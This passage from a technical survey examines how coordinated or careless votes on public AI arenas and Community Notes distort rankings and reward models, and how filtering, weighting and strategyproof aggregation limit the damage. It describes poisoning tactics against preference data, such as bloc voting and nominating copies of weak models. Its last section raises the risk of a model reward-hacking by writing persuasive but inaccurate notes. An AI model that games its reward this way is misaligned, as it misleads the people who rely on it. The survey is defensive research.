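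A reward model's scores in its weakest categories, such as mathematics or difficult prompts, predicted the outcome of training better than its average score. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any subject in which the reward model is weak during training. Testing by category could also help detect distorted votes, but only if the affected subject has its own category, so it would miss a campaign to distort votes about water filters.

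Another weakness of the test is that Arena visitors supplied both the votes used to measure accuracy and the final scores of the trained models. As with AutoEval, a reward model that has learned their tastes will do well on both. The correlation with accuracy fell slightly when the researchers corrected the final scores for style, which suggests that shared taste explains a little of it. They also caution that they used one starting model and DPO, so the results may differ for other methods. None of this work tested deliberate corruption.

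### What reward models retain from their data

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined which features of the raters and their data remain in a reward model. They used two research datasets, PRISM with about 58,000 pairs and Community with 137,000. For each dataset they trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. Their measure of memorisation for a pair is

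chance of predicting it correctly when trained on it − chance when not trained on it

In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 AI models, the strongest influence was which model had written each answer. The reward model had learned to favour the style of models that people usually preferred. When one of these models lost a comparison, the reward model often predicted the wrong winner unless it had been trained on that pair. Votes for an AI model can therefore affect how a reward model scores other text in the same style. This makes it more plausible that a campaign for one model would also influence a reward model, although the study did not include such a campaign.

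In Community, the reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from contributors with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or topics between this group and the others, and concluded that the reward model had memorised something specific to the group. An influx of new voters on a public platform, such as the school classes on compar:IA, could affect a reward model in a similar way.

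The reward models also applied simple rules too widely. They favoured longer answers and answers that complied with the request, and had to memorise exceptions, such as a brief answer or a refusal that people preferred. Memorisation was strongest for pairs in which people strongly preferred one answer. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful, since a reward model should learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise only difficult ones. The usual loss for binary labels may encourage this memorisation, because it keeps pushing the scores of even an easy pair further apart.

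The conclusions held for a larger model from the same family, but the results are associations and do not prove that any one feature caused the reward model's errors.

### Which leaderboard findings carry over

Careless votes that are spread evenly narrow the gaps between scores in a reward model, as they do on a leaderboard. The reward model also relies increasingly on length, a problem a leaderboard doesn't have because its scores are calculated without using the text.

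A bloc of voters does more damage to a ranking than the same number of careless voters, and the same is probably true for reward models. Adding 1% to 5% of one-sided data was enough to change what models wrote, whereas 16% to 33% of labels had to be swapped at random to halve the score gap. But these experiments measured different outcomes, and the one-sided data included new responses as well as new labels. A fair comparison would keep the responses fixed and change the same number of labels, once at random and once in a single direction.

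Two votes could change the leader of Chatbot Arena, although they moved the scores by only about 0.002. A shift that small matters only for who ranks first, and a language model trained on scores that differed by so little would behave almost identically. For a reward model, the greater danger is in subjects with very few votes.

Several other effects remain untested on reward models, including herding, page position, false votes on comparisons without the favoured model, floods of prompts that suit one model, and copies of a weak rival. A researcher could test many of these with public data by adding a simulated campaign to past arena votes, training one reward model with it and one without, and comparing the scores they give the favoured model's answers to prompts outside the campaign. Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments used a reward model with 1 billion parameters, so such a test need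 not require a large laboratory's resources.

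## Filtering and weighting data before training

Before training, a developer can delete suspect votes from a public dataset or give them less weight. Some filters select votes by contributor, others by prompt or individual label. Any of them can also remove honest votes, and few published tests measure how many.

### Comparing a voter with past votes

A platform can require a login, limit how often each account votes and check for bots, although Zhao and colleagues' script got past Arena's bot checks. The operator can then compare each voter's record with earlier votes. Chiang and colleagues describe such a test for Chatbot Arena, which treats each IP address as one voter. For every vote, it calculates

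p = (1 + earlier votes on the same pair that favoured the second model at least as much) / (1 + all earlier votes on the pair)

Each pair lists its two models in a fixed order. Suppose the second model has won 20 of 100 earlier votes. A new vote for it has p = 21/101, or 0.21. A vote for the first model has p = 1, because every earlier vote favoured the second model at least as much as this one does. The test then combines the voter's results:

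M = −2 × sum of ln p over the voter's votes

Unlikely votes have a small p and raise M. The test checks M at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks. It flags the voter if M exceeds a threshold, which depends on the number of votes so far and on α, the rate of false alarms the operator will accept.

To evaluate the test, Chiang and colleagues picked 25 anomalous voters, who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal voters with at least 50 votes each. At α = 0.1, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous voters and one normal voter. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but the test found only 52% of the anomalous voters (13 of 25). The 90% figure is roughly the share of flagged voters who were anomalous (13 of 14).

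Half of the voters in this evaluation were anomalous, which is unlikely on a real site. If 20 voters in 1,000 were anomalous, a test with the same error rates would flag about 10 of them and about 39 normal voters, so only about one in five flagged voters would be anomalous. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single wrongly flagged voter.

The voters whom the test missed had behaved abnormally only some of the time. The formula, applied as printed, would also miss other kinds of voter:

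- **People who vote only a few times.** Someone who leaves after three votes, which is already more than Arena's average, has only about a 14% chance of reaching even one of the five random checks.
- **Supporters of a fairly strong model.** After 50 votes, the threshold is about 131. Fifty votes for a model that usually wins 20% of the time give an M of about 161, but 50 votes for one that usually wins 40% give only about 92.
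- **People who click at random.** On pairs where the second model usually wins 20% of the time, 50 random votes give an M of about 80 on average.
- **Anyone who votes for the first model in the list.** These votes add nothing to M, however unusual they are. An operator could fix this by running the test in both directions.

A campaign that uses many IP addresses could keep each address below the threshold. The test can also flag a careful voter who often disagrees with the majority, because it measures only how unusual the votes are.

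### Selecting and balancing prompts

The simplest filter for prompts removes duplicates. Singh and colleagues found that some Arena prompts reappear word for word from one month to the next. A program can also find near-copies by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Removing repeats limits what someone can gain by submitting the same prompt many times.

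However, repeated prompts are not always redundant. In an arena, the same prompt usually gets a different pair of answers, which creates a new comparison. If ten people vote on the same two answers and split seven to three, a developer should merge the votes into one pair with a graded target, as VPO does, instead of keeping the first vote and deleting the other nine.

A stricter filter keeps only prompts that seem likely to produce informative comparisons. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how the research group behind Chatbot Arena built the ArenaHard test set this way:

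1. It converted 200,000 prompts from the site into embeddings and grouped them into more than 4,000 topics.
2. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 7, with one point for each criterion it met. The criteria included specificity, complexity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy.
3. The group kept 250 topics whose prompts scored at least 6 on average.
4. It drew two prompts at random from each of these topics, for a total of 500.

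Higher-scoring prompts separated strong models from weaker ones more clearly. When another language model judged the answers, GPT-4's win rate over a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose with the prompt's score. Taking two prompts from every topic stops any one topic from dominating.

LMSYS designed the pipeline for a benchmark and did not train a reward model on the selected prompts. It acknowledges that the language models may have biased the selection. Most of the selected prompts are well-defined technical problems, so a reward model trained only on them would learn little about everyday requests. Someone who wants help with a condolence letter may write a vague prompt, but the reward model still has to score the answers.

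Balancing keeps all the prompts and changes how much each category counts. A simple rule is

weight = intended share of the category / actual share of the category

Weighting votes to match a fixed language mix protects a leaderboard from the campaign described earlier, in which model A's supporters raised the share of Hungarian prompts from 5% to 25%. If the operator fixes the intended Hungarian share at 5%, each Hungarian vote counts as 0.2 votes and each English vote as about 1.27. A's overall win rate then stays at 42% instead of rising to 50%.

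Giving every category an equal share could make manipulation easier. If a topic with 50 votes counts as much as one with 2,000, each vote in the small topic has 40 times the weight, so a few strategic votes there would have a large effect. Balancing by topic also leaves other imbalances, such as in language. In early 2024, the largest of 600 topic groups on Chatbot Arena held only about 1% of the prompts, but 77% of the conversations were in English.

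### Four ways to find unreliable labels

Filters for individual labels look for pairs in which the rejected response may really be the better one. The main methods are:

- **A committee of reward models.** Several existing reward models score both responses. The label is suspect if most or all of them prefer the rejected one.
- **A threshold on the margin or loss.** The developer trains a reward model on the dataset itself and subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. Pairs with the smallest margins are suspect. A threshold on the Bradley-Terry loss selects the same pairs, because the loss rises as the margin falls. A margin of −1.2, for instance, gives a loss of 1.46.
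- **A language model as judge.** A general model such as GPT-4o rates both responses, and the label is suspect if the rejected one gets the higher rating.
- **Rules of thumb about the text.** These include how many topics a prompt covers, or how much the prompt helps a language model to predict the response.

The developer can then delete suspect pairs or flip their labels. Flipping keeps more data, but it assumes that the opposite label is correct.

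### How well 13 cleaning methods worked

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 versions of these methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets: Anthropic's HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF (labelled by people and AI systems together) and HelpSteer2 (labelled by hired annotators). They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version, and a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored its answers. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods:

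| Cleaning method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Delete if most of the committee disagrees | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of the committee disagrees | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Delete the pairs with the smallest margins | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Delete if GPT-4o disagrees | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
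| Flip if GPT-4o disagrees | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep 6,000 prompts on varied topics | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Only one of the 13 cleaning methods improved the average score on all four datasets. It deleted a pair when more than half of a committee of six reward models disagreed with the label. Across the 52 combinations of method and dataset, cleaning raised the score in 22 and lowered it in 30, so a developer who picks a method without testing it is about as likely to harm the model as to help it.

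Deleting pairs that the committee rejected usually worked better than flipping their labels. Yeh and Li examined 50 rejected pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt are likely to be generic or invented, so flipping the label does not help. Some of the rejected labels were correct, and flipping them introduced errors.

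The method that kept prompts on varied topics did not use the labels. Training on the roughly 4% of HH it selected still gave better results than training on the full dataset, which suggests that much of HH is repetitive. This is the closest the benchmark comes to testing the removal of duplicates.

The committee's advantage was less consistent in other conditions. With four other language models, deleting by committee majority always helped on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it lowered the score in five of eight cases on the other two datasets. When a different reward model scored the answers, no cleaning method beat the uncleaned version of UltraFeedback. The evaluation also risks circularity. Reward models often learn from overlapping data and may score answers similarly, so using one to score the results could favour data that others had selected.

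Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare each model trained on cleaned data with its uncleaned counterpart. When a committee's majority vote determined which data to delete, the model trained on cleaned data won or tied in 65% to 77% of comparisons. Counting ties makes these figures look better than they are, since two identical models would also win or tie more than half the time if ties were common.

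None of the four datasets consists of votes from a public platform, and the experiments trained language models without a separate reward model. The experiments also do not show how many of the deleted labels were wrong, because nobody knows the correct label for every pair.

### What a committee's disagreement means

An earlier study looked more closely at the labels that a committee rejects. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had eight highly rated reward models score the pairs in HH:

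| Reward models that agreed with the label | Share of HH |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

For more than 25% of the pairs, at least five of the eight reward models preferred the response that the crowdworker had rejected. The labels on these pairs may not all be wrong, because the reward models could share a bias or a pair might have no clearly better response.

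To find out why the labels and the committee disagreed, the researchers asked three people to re-judge 40 pairs from each row of the table. These annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Among the pairs where no reward model agreed with the label and most of the new annotators also rejected it, the researchers attributed 64% to clear mistakes by the original crowdworkers. In one such pair, a user who had mentioned board games asked for other date ideas, and the crowdworker preferred a response that suggested board games again.

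Disagreements among the three annotators over a pair of answers had other causes. Only 2% of these pairs involved a clear mistake, while 94% involved subjective questions, or people who applied different criteria or had different thresholds for a good answer. For example, one answer about what to do in San Diego recommended Legoland and another recommended shopping.

Disagreement with a label by all the reward models is therefore reasonable evidence of a mistake, while a split among them may only indicate that people's tastes differ. The evidence is limited because the annotators judged only 160 pairs in total. It also does not establish an error rate for public votes, which come from different people working without instructions. In PrefCleanBench, deleting labels only when all the reward models disagreed with them improved the trained model on just one of the four datasets, although this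 might seem the safer choice.

### Weighting instead of deleting

Even doubtful labels may be useful. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI study behind the TL;DR dataset, found that filtering its labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding annotators who often disagreed with the researchers did not help either.

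One way to keep doubtful labels while limiting their influence is to give each pair a weight. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, published a method in October 2026 that learns these weights from a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target set. It works as follows:

1. Give every training pair a weight of 1, and train a reward model on the sum of weight × loss over all pairs.
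2. Measure the reward model's loss on the target set.
3. For each training pair, calculate how a slightly higher weight would have changed the target loss. This requires tracing the effect of the pair through the training steps, and the result is called a metagradient.
4. Lower the weights of pairs that increase the target loss and raise the weights of pairs that reduce it. Then repeat.

The update for each pair is

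new weight = max(0, old weight − η × metagradient)

where η sets the size of the step. To reduce the cost, the method usually traces only 5–10% of a training run at a time.

The researchers tested weighting on reward models, using 155,577 votes from Arena. In one experiment, the target set consisted of science, mathematics and coding comparisons judged by qualified annotators or against known correct answers. On separate test pairs of the same kind, the loss was 0.663 without weights and 0.557 with them. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693, so the model trained without weights had learned very little from Arena's votes about which technical answers were correct.

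Weighting also beat deletion in a separate comparison. The best deletion method, which removed 10% of the pairs, reached a loss of 0.619, against 0.578 for weighting. Another method kept only 10% of the pairs and had a loss of 1.739, far worse than giving both responses in each pair equal scores. This filter had accidentally created a strong preference for short answers. People had preferred the shorter response in 81% of the pairs it kept, compared with 40% of the full dataset.

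In another experiment, Driss and colleagues mixed in 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. These examples made the unweighted reward model worse, especially when they made up a large share of the data. Weighting removed the damage in almost all cases, even though the method did not use Arena's flags.

A developer does not have to repeat the full procedure for each new batch of votes, because the researchers also trained a simple formula that calculates a vote's weight from the embeddings of the prompt and the two responses. They trained the formula using a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the weights still helped when they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on votes not used to train the formula.

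The results depend heavily on the target set, because the method treats whatever improves performance on it as good data. If the target set contains only technical questions, sincere votes on poems may lose weight because they do not help with programming. The weights can also overfit. With one target set of expert prompts, the first few updates improved results on new pairs, but later ones made them worse.

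Trusted comparisons are expensive, so a developer also has to decide whether to use them for training or for setting the weights. In this study, reserving 250 for the weights and training on the rest worked best. Four of the seven researchers are affiliated with Arena, which has an interest in making its votes more useful. The researchers did not train language models with the new reward models, so it is unknown how much the lower loss would improve a chatbot's answers.

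### How a filter removes a sincere minority

Majority opinion is a tempting standard when no trusted target set exists. Suppose 1,000 people choose between a detailed answer, A, and a concise one, B. Of these voters, 900 are attentive, and 80% of them prefer A. The other 100 click at random:

| Voters | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 720 | 180 |
| Careless | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 770 | 230 |

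A filter that deletes every vote against the majority removes the 230 votes for B. Of these, 180 (78%) are sincere votes from people who had read the answers. The filter also keeps half of the careless votes, because they happened to agree with the majority.

Filtering has made the dataset less accurate. The careless votes had reduced the score gap only from 1.39 to 1.21, as in the earlier example with one random vote in ten. After filtering, every remaining vote is for A, so training keeps widening the gap. A reward model trained on many such pairs would learn that concise answers are much worse, even though one in five attentive people prefers them.

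Filtering out the contributors who agree least with the majority across their whole record can still remove sincere people. If a minority sincerely disagreed with the majority on every comparison, while careless voters agreed with it half the time, the filter would remove the sincere minority first.

It works better when the minority disagrees on only some questions. Suppose its members side with the majority on 70% of pairs, and the platform drops anyone whose agreement rate is below 60%:

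| Votes per person | Careless voters dropped | Minority voters dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 11% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% |

Some filtering methods need many votes from each contributor, and most arena visitors cast too few. A committee of reward models doesn't need many votes per person, but if its models all reflect the majority's taste, it will also delete the minority's votes. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints.

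It is safer to look for signs of carelessness that do not depend on which answer won. An operator could look for votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read the answers, or for people who always click the button on the same side. Gold questions with clear answers can also test attention without penalising unusual taste. A scoring rule that accounts for each voter's reliability can avoid deleting votes outright, though it may still reduce the minority's influence if it measures reliability by agreement with other voters.

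### How to validate a filter

The most direct test of a filter is to have careful people judge random samples of the pairs it deleted and the pairs it kept, without telling them which are which. They should be able to answer that both responses are bad or that the choice is a matter of taste. If they agree with the original voter on half of the deleted pairs, the filter is removing many good votes. A sample of 200 deleted pairs would be enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about seven percentage points.

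Even careful judges are an imperfect standard. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check Arena votes using a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The students agreed with one another on 79% to 90% of pairs and with the original voters on 73% to 83%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between these rates to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. Most of the disagreement between the students came from prompts without a single correct answer.

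Agreement between language models is a weaker check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), three leading models assessed answers to health questions against 454 criteria and agreed on 81.5% of them. One model matched the consensus 97% of the time, but, as the paper notes, its own vote helped form that consensus. The models could also share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.

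A developer should also compare the data before and after filtering. If the filter removes far more votes in one language, on one topic or in favour of shorter answers, the developer needs to find out why. Adding artificial votes to the dataset can help measure the filter's errors. These should include random votes, votes from a bloc that supports one model, and votes from a consistent minority with different tastes. The developer knows which group each artificial vote belongs to, and so can count how many from each group the filter removes.

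Finally, the developer can train one reward model on the filtered data and another on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so that the amount of data does not affect the comparison. Both models should be tested on an unfiltered test set, because filtering the test data can make a reward model look more accurate without improving it. In the example with 1,000 voters, a reward model that always prefers A would match 77% of the original votes but 100% of the filtered ones.

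## Aggregation rules that limit each contributor's influence

A filter can remove only the bad votes it can detect, and a strategic vote can look exactly like an honest one. Operators can still limit the damage from undetected votes by changing how votes are combined, so that nobody gains much by misreporting.

Suppose five people each propose a score for a response, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own proposal. Their honest proposals are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8. The fifth person then exaggerates:

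| Reported scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 26 | 8 | 4 |

If the platform uses the mean, the fifth person gets exactly the result they want by exaggerating. A maximum score of 10 would reduce the effect, but reporting 10 would still raise the mean to 4.8. The median stays at 4 if the fifth person reports any score above 4. Reporting less than 4 could only lower the median, moving it further from 8.

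The median limits the effect of exaggeration, but it also hides how strongly a minority really feels. If three people report 4 and two report 10, the median is 4, the same as if all five had reported 4. The median also offers no protection against a coordinated majority, since any three of the five can set it to whatever value they like.

### What strategyproof means in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies the median to reward learning. Each of k contributors labels n comparisons that the developer picked in advance. Every response has d features, such as length or politeness, and each contributor has a private weight for each feature. A contributor's reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that contributor's weight.

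Honest contributors label according to the Bradley-Terry model using their real rewards, while strategic contributors label as if they had different weights. Strategic contributors care about the responses that the trained language model will write, and they care about the reward model only because it affects those responses.

A training method is strategyproof if the following holds for every contributor, whatever labels the others give:

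expected benefit from honest labels ≥ expected benefit from labels based on any other weights

A contributor's benefit is the average reward of the trained model's responses, calculated using the contributor's real weights. A method is ε-strategyproof if misreporting can increase that benefit by at most a small amount ε.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof. One of them aims for the highest average reward across contributors. In the worst case, a single strategic contributor who exaggerates a feature that nobody cares about can deprive the group of almost all the benefit it could have had.

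For example, suppose a model can write either detailed answers without emoji or brief answers with emoji. Nine people give detail a weight of 1, the tenth gives it −1, and nobody cares about emoji. Detailed answers have a detail value of 1 and brief ones −1, so their average rewards are 0.8 and −0.8. The tenth person then always picks the answer with emoji, as if emoji had a weight of 20. The average emoji weight rises to 2, which raises the average reward for brief answers to −0.8 + 2 = 1.2, and the model learns to write briefly. If the developer had used the median weight for each feature, the emoji weight would have been 0 and the model would have learned to write detailed answers.

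### The cost of ruling out misreporting

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any method that prevents all such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward with k contributors, however much data it has. Their proof treats responses as candidates in an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same contributor, even if everyone else wants the opposite, or always choose between the same two responses, even if both are worthless to everyone.

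Suppose each of ten people has a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to all ten. A method that always follows one person achieves an average of 0.1, while the compromise would achieve 0.99. This is a worst case, and following any one person works well if the ten largely agree.

### A median of estimated preferences

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the language model can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

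1. Estimate each contributor's weights from that person's labels alone, by finding the weights that make those labels most probable.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each estimate, which gets narrower as the person labels more comparisons.
3. Take the median weight for each feature. Since the weights are uncertain, do this for every combination of weights within the margins, which gives a set of possible medians.
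4. Score each policy, meaning each way the language model could respond, by its lowest average reward under any of the possible medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest of these scores.

With plenty of data, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If most contributors give a feature a positive weight, its median weight is positive, and the best policy raises that feature as far as it can. If the median is negative, the best policy lowers the feature as far as it can. The vote on each feature is therefore between two options, so nobody gains by voting for the one they like less.

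With limited data, errors in the estimates leave some room for manipulation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a contributor can gain at most

coverage factor × √(d / n)

The coverage factor is large when the comparisons a contributor labelled provide little information about some of the policies the model might adopt. Contributors cannot change it, because it depends on the comparisons, not the labels. Four times as many labels per person would halve the limit.

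The average reward also has a guarantee. If everyone labels honestly, it falls short of the best possible by at most about

√(d / k) + coverage factor × k × √(d / n)

where this coverage factor concerns only the best policy. Adding people reduces the √(d / k) term, which reflects the gap between the median and the mean, but increases the other one. If the number of contributors doubles, each must label four times as many comparisons to keep that other term the same, or eight times as many in total. The bound also relies on the median weight approaching the mean as the group grows, which would not happen if a minority felt much more strongly than everyone else.

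The algorithm's main requirement is a record of who gave each label. SHP contains only vote totals, so a developer could not match labels to contributors. Arenas can group votes by account or IP address, but most visitors cast too few votes for the algorithm to estimate their weights. OpenAssistant's volunteers contributed more, but only some of their tasks were rankings.

The assumption about features is also hard to meet. A model can hardly add detail without making its answers longer, so someone who dislikes detail might gain by pretending to dislike length. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results but do not test them in experiments, and they leave reward functions that are not simple weighted sums to future work. Their results therefore help explain what limits manipulation, but they do not yet offer a method ready for public votes.

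### Giving less weight to low-ranked models

Fleisig and colleagues propose a rule that needs no information about voters. It targets strategic nomination, in which someone enters copies of a weak model to help a stronger one. The rule adapts the version of the Borda count used in Nauru, where a candidate gets 1/r points for being ranked in place r on a ballot. Arena visitors don't rank all the models, so the researchers use one ranking for everybody, based on how many rivals each model beats in direct comparisons. They then multiply every win by a weight that depends on the winner's rank r:

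weight = (1 − b) + b / r

The setting b ranges from 0 to 1, and b = 0 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At b = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1, a win by the second as 0.625, and a win by the tenth as 0.325.

In the earlier example of nomination, A overtook B when someone added a copy of C, because A won 72% of its comparisons with C and B only 65%. B beats both of the others directly, so it ranks first, with A second and C third. The weights at b = 0.75 change their records against C:

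| Model | Weighted wins over C | C's weighted wins | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 × 0.625 = 0.45 | 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14 | 76% |
| B | 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 79% |

B now has the better record against C, so extra copies of C no longer help A overtake B. But this works because the weights exaggerate B's strength, since voters preferred B to C only 65% of the time. That may be acceptable on a leaderboard, where only the order matters, but a reward model trained with the same weights would misestimate how strong people's preferences are.

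Fleisig and colleagues repeated their nomination test on the same 55 models with several values of b:

| b | Largest gain in places | Average gain in places | Correlation with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

The researchers recommend b = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. The average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the rule prevents extreme jumps but not small ones. Even when nobody is manipulating the ranking, the rule swaps the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models (a correlation of 0.946). The researchers chose b using the same votes they used to measure the gains, and another leaderboard might need a different value.

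The test covered only nomination. A bloc of voters large enough to change the winners of the direct comparisons would also change the weights. Fleisig and colleagues considered a version closer to Nauru's system, which ranks the models separately for different groups of voters. The results became less stable as the groups got smaller.

They also outline a defence against floods of similar prompts. It adds up the scores of similar prompts and responses before comparing the two sides, so each further comparison of the same kind has less effect. They have not tested it, and calculating the similarities could take a lot of computation.

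### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, has used a rule of this general type on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X does not simply publish the notes with the highest average. As Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe it, the scoring model treats each rating as a sum:

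rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline is the average level of all ratings, and leniency is how generously a particular rater tends to rate. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates all the values together by finding those that fit the ratings best, with a penalty on large values, and it uses no separate data on anyone's politics.

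Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Ignoring the small penalties, two notes would score as follows:

| Note | Ratings | Average | Viewpoint | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | All 90 raters in one camp say helpful, all 10 in the other say unhelpful | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bridging | 80% of each camp say helpful | 0.80 | 0 | 0.3 |

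Viewpoint alone explains every rating of the partisan note (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for its supporters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for its opponents), so the note gets no credit for quality. Another thousand supporters from the same camp would not change this. A note gets a high quality score only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it highly.

A filter that deletes votes against the majority would have removed the ten "unhelpful" ratings, but here they keep the note from being published. This protects raters in the minority, but it also lets a camp block an accurate note by rating it unhelpful.

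New raters are a weak point. The model scores their viewpoint as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate it, so until then even partisan support for a note counts as evidence of the note's quality.

### Weighting raters by how well they track quality

Once the model has accounted for viewpoint and leniency, it gives every rater the same influence, even someone who rates at random. Goyal, Arora and Goel propose a version with one extra number per rater, ρ, which measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to quality:

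rating = baseline + leniency + ρ × quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The estimated quality of a note then becomes a weighted average:

quality = sum of (ρ × adjusted rating) / (sum of ρ² + λ)

An adjusted rating is the rating minus the baseline, the leniency and the viewpoint term. The sums run over everyone who rated the note, and λ is a small constant that pulls the estimate towards zero when the note has few ratings. Each rater's ρ starts at 1, as in the existing model, and falls towards zero if their adjusted ratings are unrelated to the notes' estimated quality.

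Goyal and colleagues found that giving more weight to raters whose ratings are easy to predict favors partisans, because someone who always votes with their own camp is highly predictable. The weights from such a scheme rose sharply with the strength of a rater's partisanship, while ρ had almost no correlation with it (−0.075).

The researchers tested their version on 45 million ratings of political notes from the six months before the US presidential election in November 2024. Most raters had a ρ close to 1, while those in the bottom 1% had less than half the normal influence. The measure is reliable only for active raters. The team split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated sensitivity to quality in each. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but 0.33 for those with 20 to 50, and a typical arena visitor casts far fewer votes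 than that.

On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, the new version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the existing one to reach the same accuracy. Accuracy here means closeness to the same model's later estimate, since nobody knows a note's true quality. A model that quickly settled on the wrong answer would also do well on this test, so Goyal and colleagues generated artificial ratings for notes of known quality. The new version recovered that quality more accurately at every share of bad raters from none to half.

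To simulate a coordinated attack, they formed 100 groups of raters from the real data. Every group gave the lowest rating to well-regarded notes from the opposite camp. The researchers report the average squared shift in the notes' quality scores, from which the typical shift follows by taking the square root:

| Raters per group | Typical shift, existing model | Typical shift, with ρ | Reduction in squared shift |
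|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 31% |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the quality scores. Even with the new version, the largest attack moved its targets' scores by nearly half a standard deviation, so the new version reduces the effect of coordinated attacks but doesn't stop them. It was better at recognising raters who consistently behaved badly. When the team replaced all of some raters' ratings with partisan, random or always-helpful ones, those raters' average ρ fell to between about 0.5 and 0.6.

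Goyal and colleagues warn that people can game a reputation score too. An attacker could rate many notes honestly to raise their ρ, then use the extra influence on a few targets. A large enough group could also shift the quality estimates used to judge every rater. An expert who spots an error that others miss loses influence at first and regains it only if later raters agree. The researchers do not claim that their version is strategyproof.

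### Training models to write notes

Community Notes ratings could also serve as training data. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. Three of the nine researchers work on Community Notes at X. They call their training method reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it has three steps:

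1. Train a reward model to predict how different types of rater would rate a note.
2. Put the predicted ratings through the Community Notes formula to estimate the note's quality score.
3. Use that score as the reward when training the language model that writes the notes.

An ordinary reward model learns from pooled votes, so one large camp can dominate its scores. In this proposal, the reward model predicts each camp's ratings separately, and the formula then combines them. A note that only one camp would like therefore earns little reward.

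Optimising an imperfect score remains a danger under the proposal. Li and colleagues think a model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes that raters find helpful. It might also settle on a bland, inoffensive style, which they suggest countering by rewarding novelty. Language models could also write more notes than people have time to rate. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trained model.

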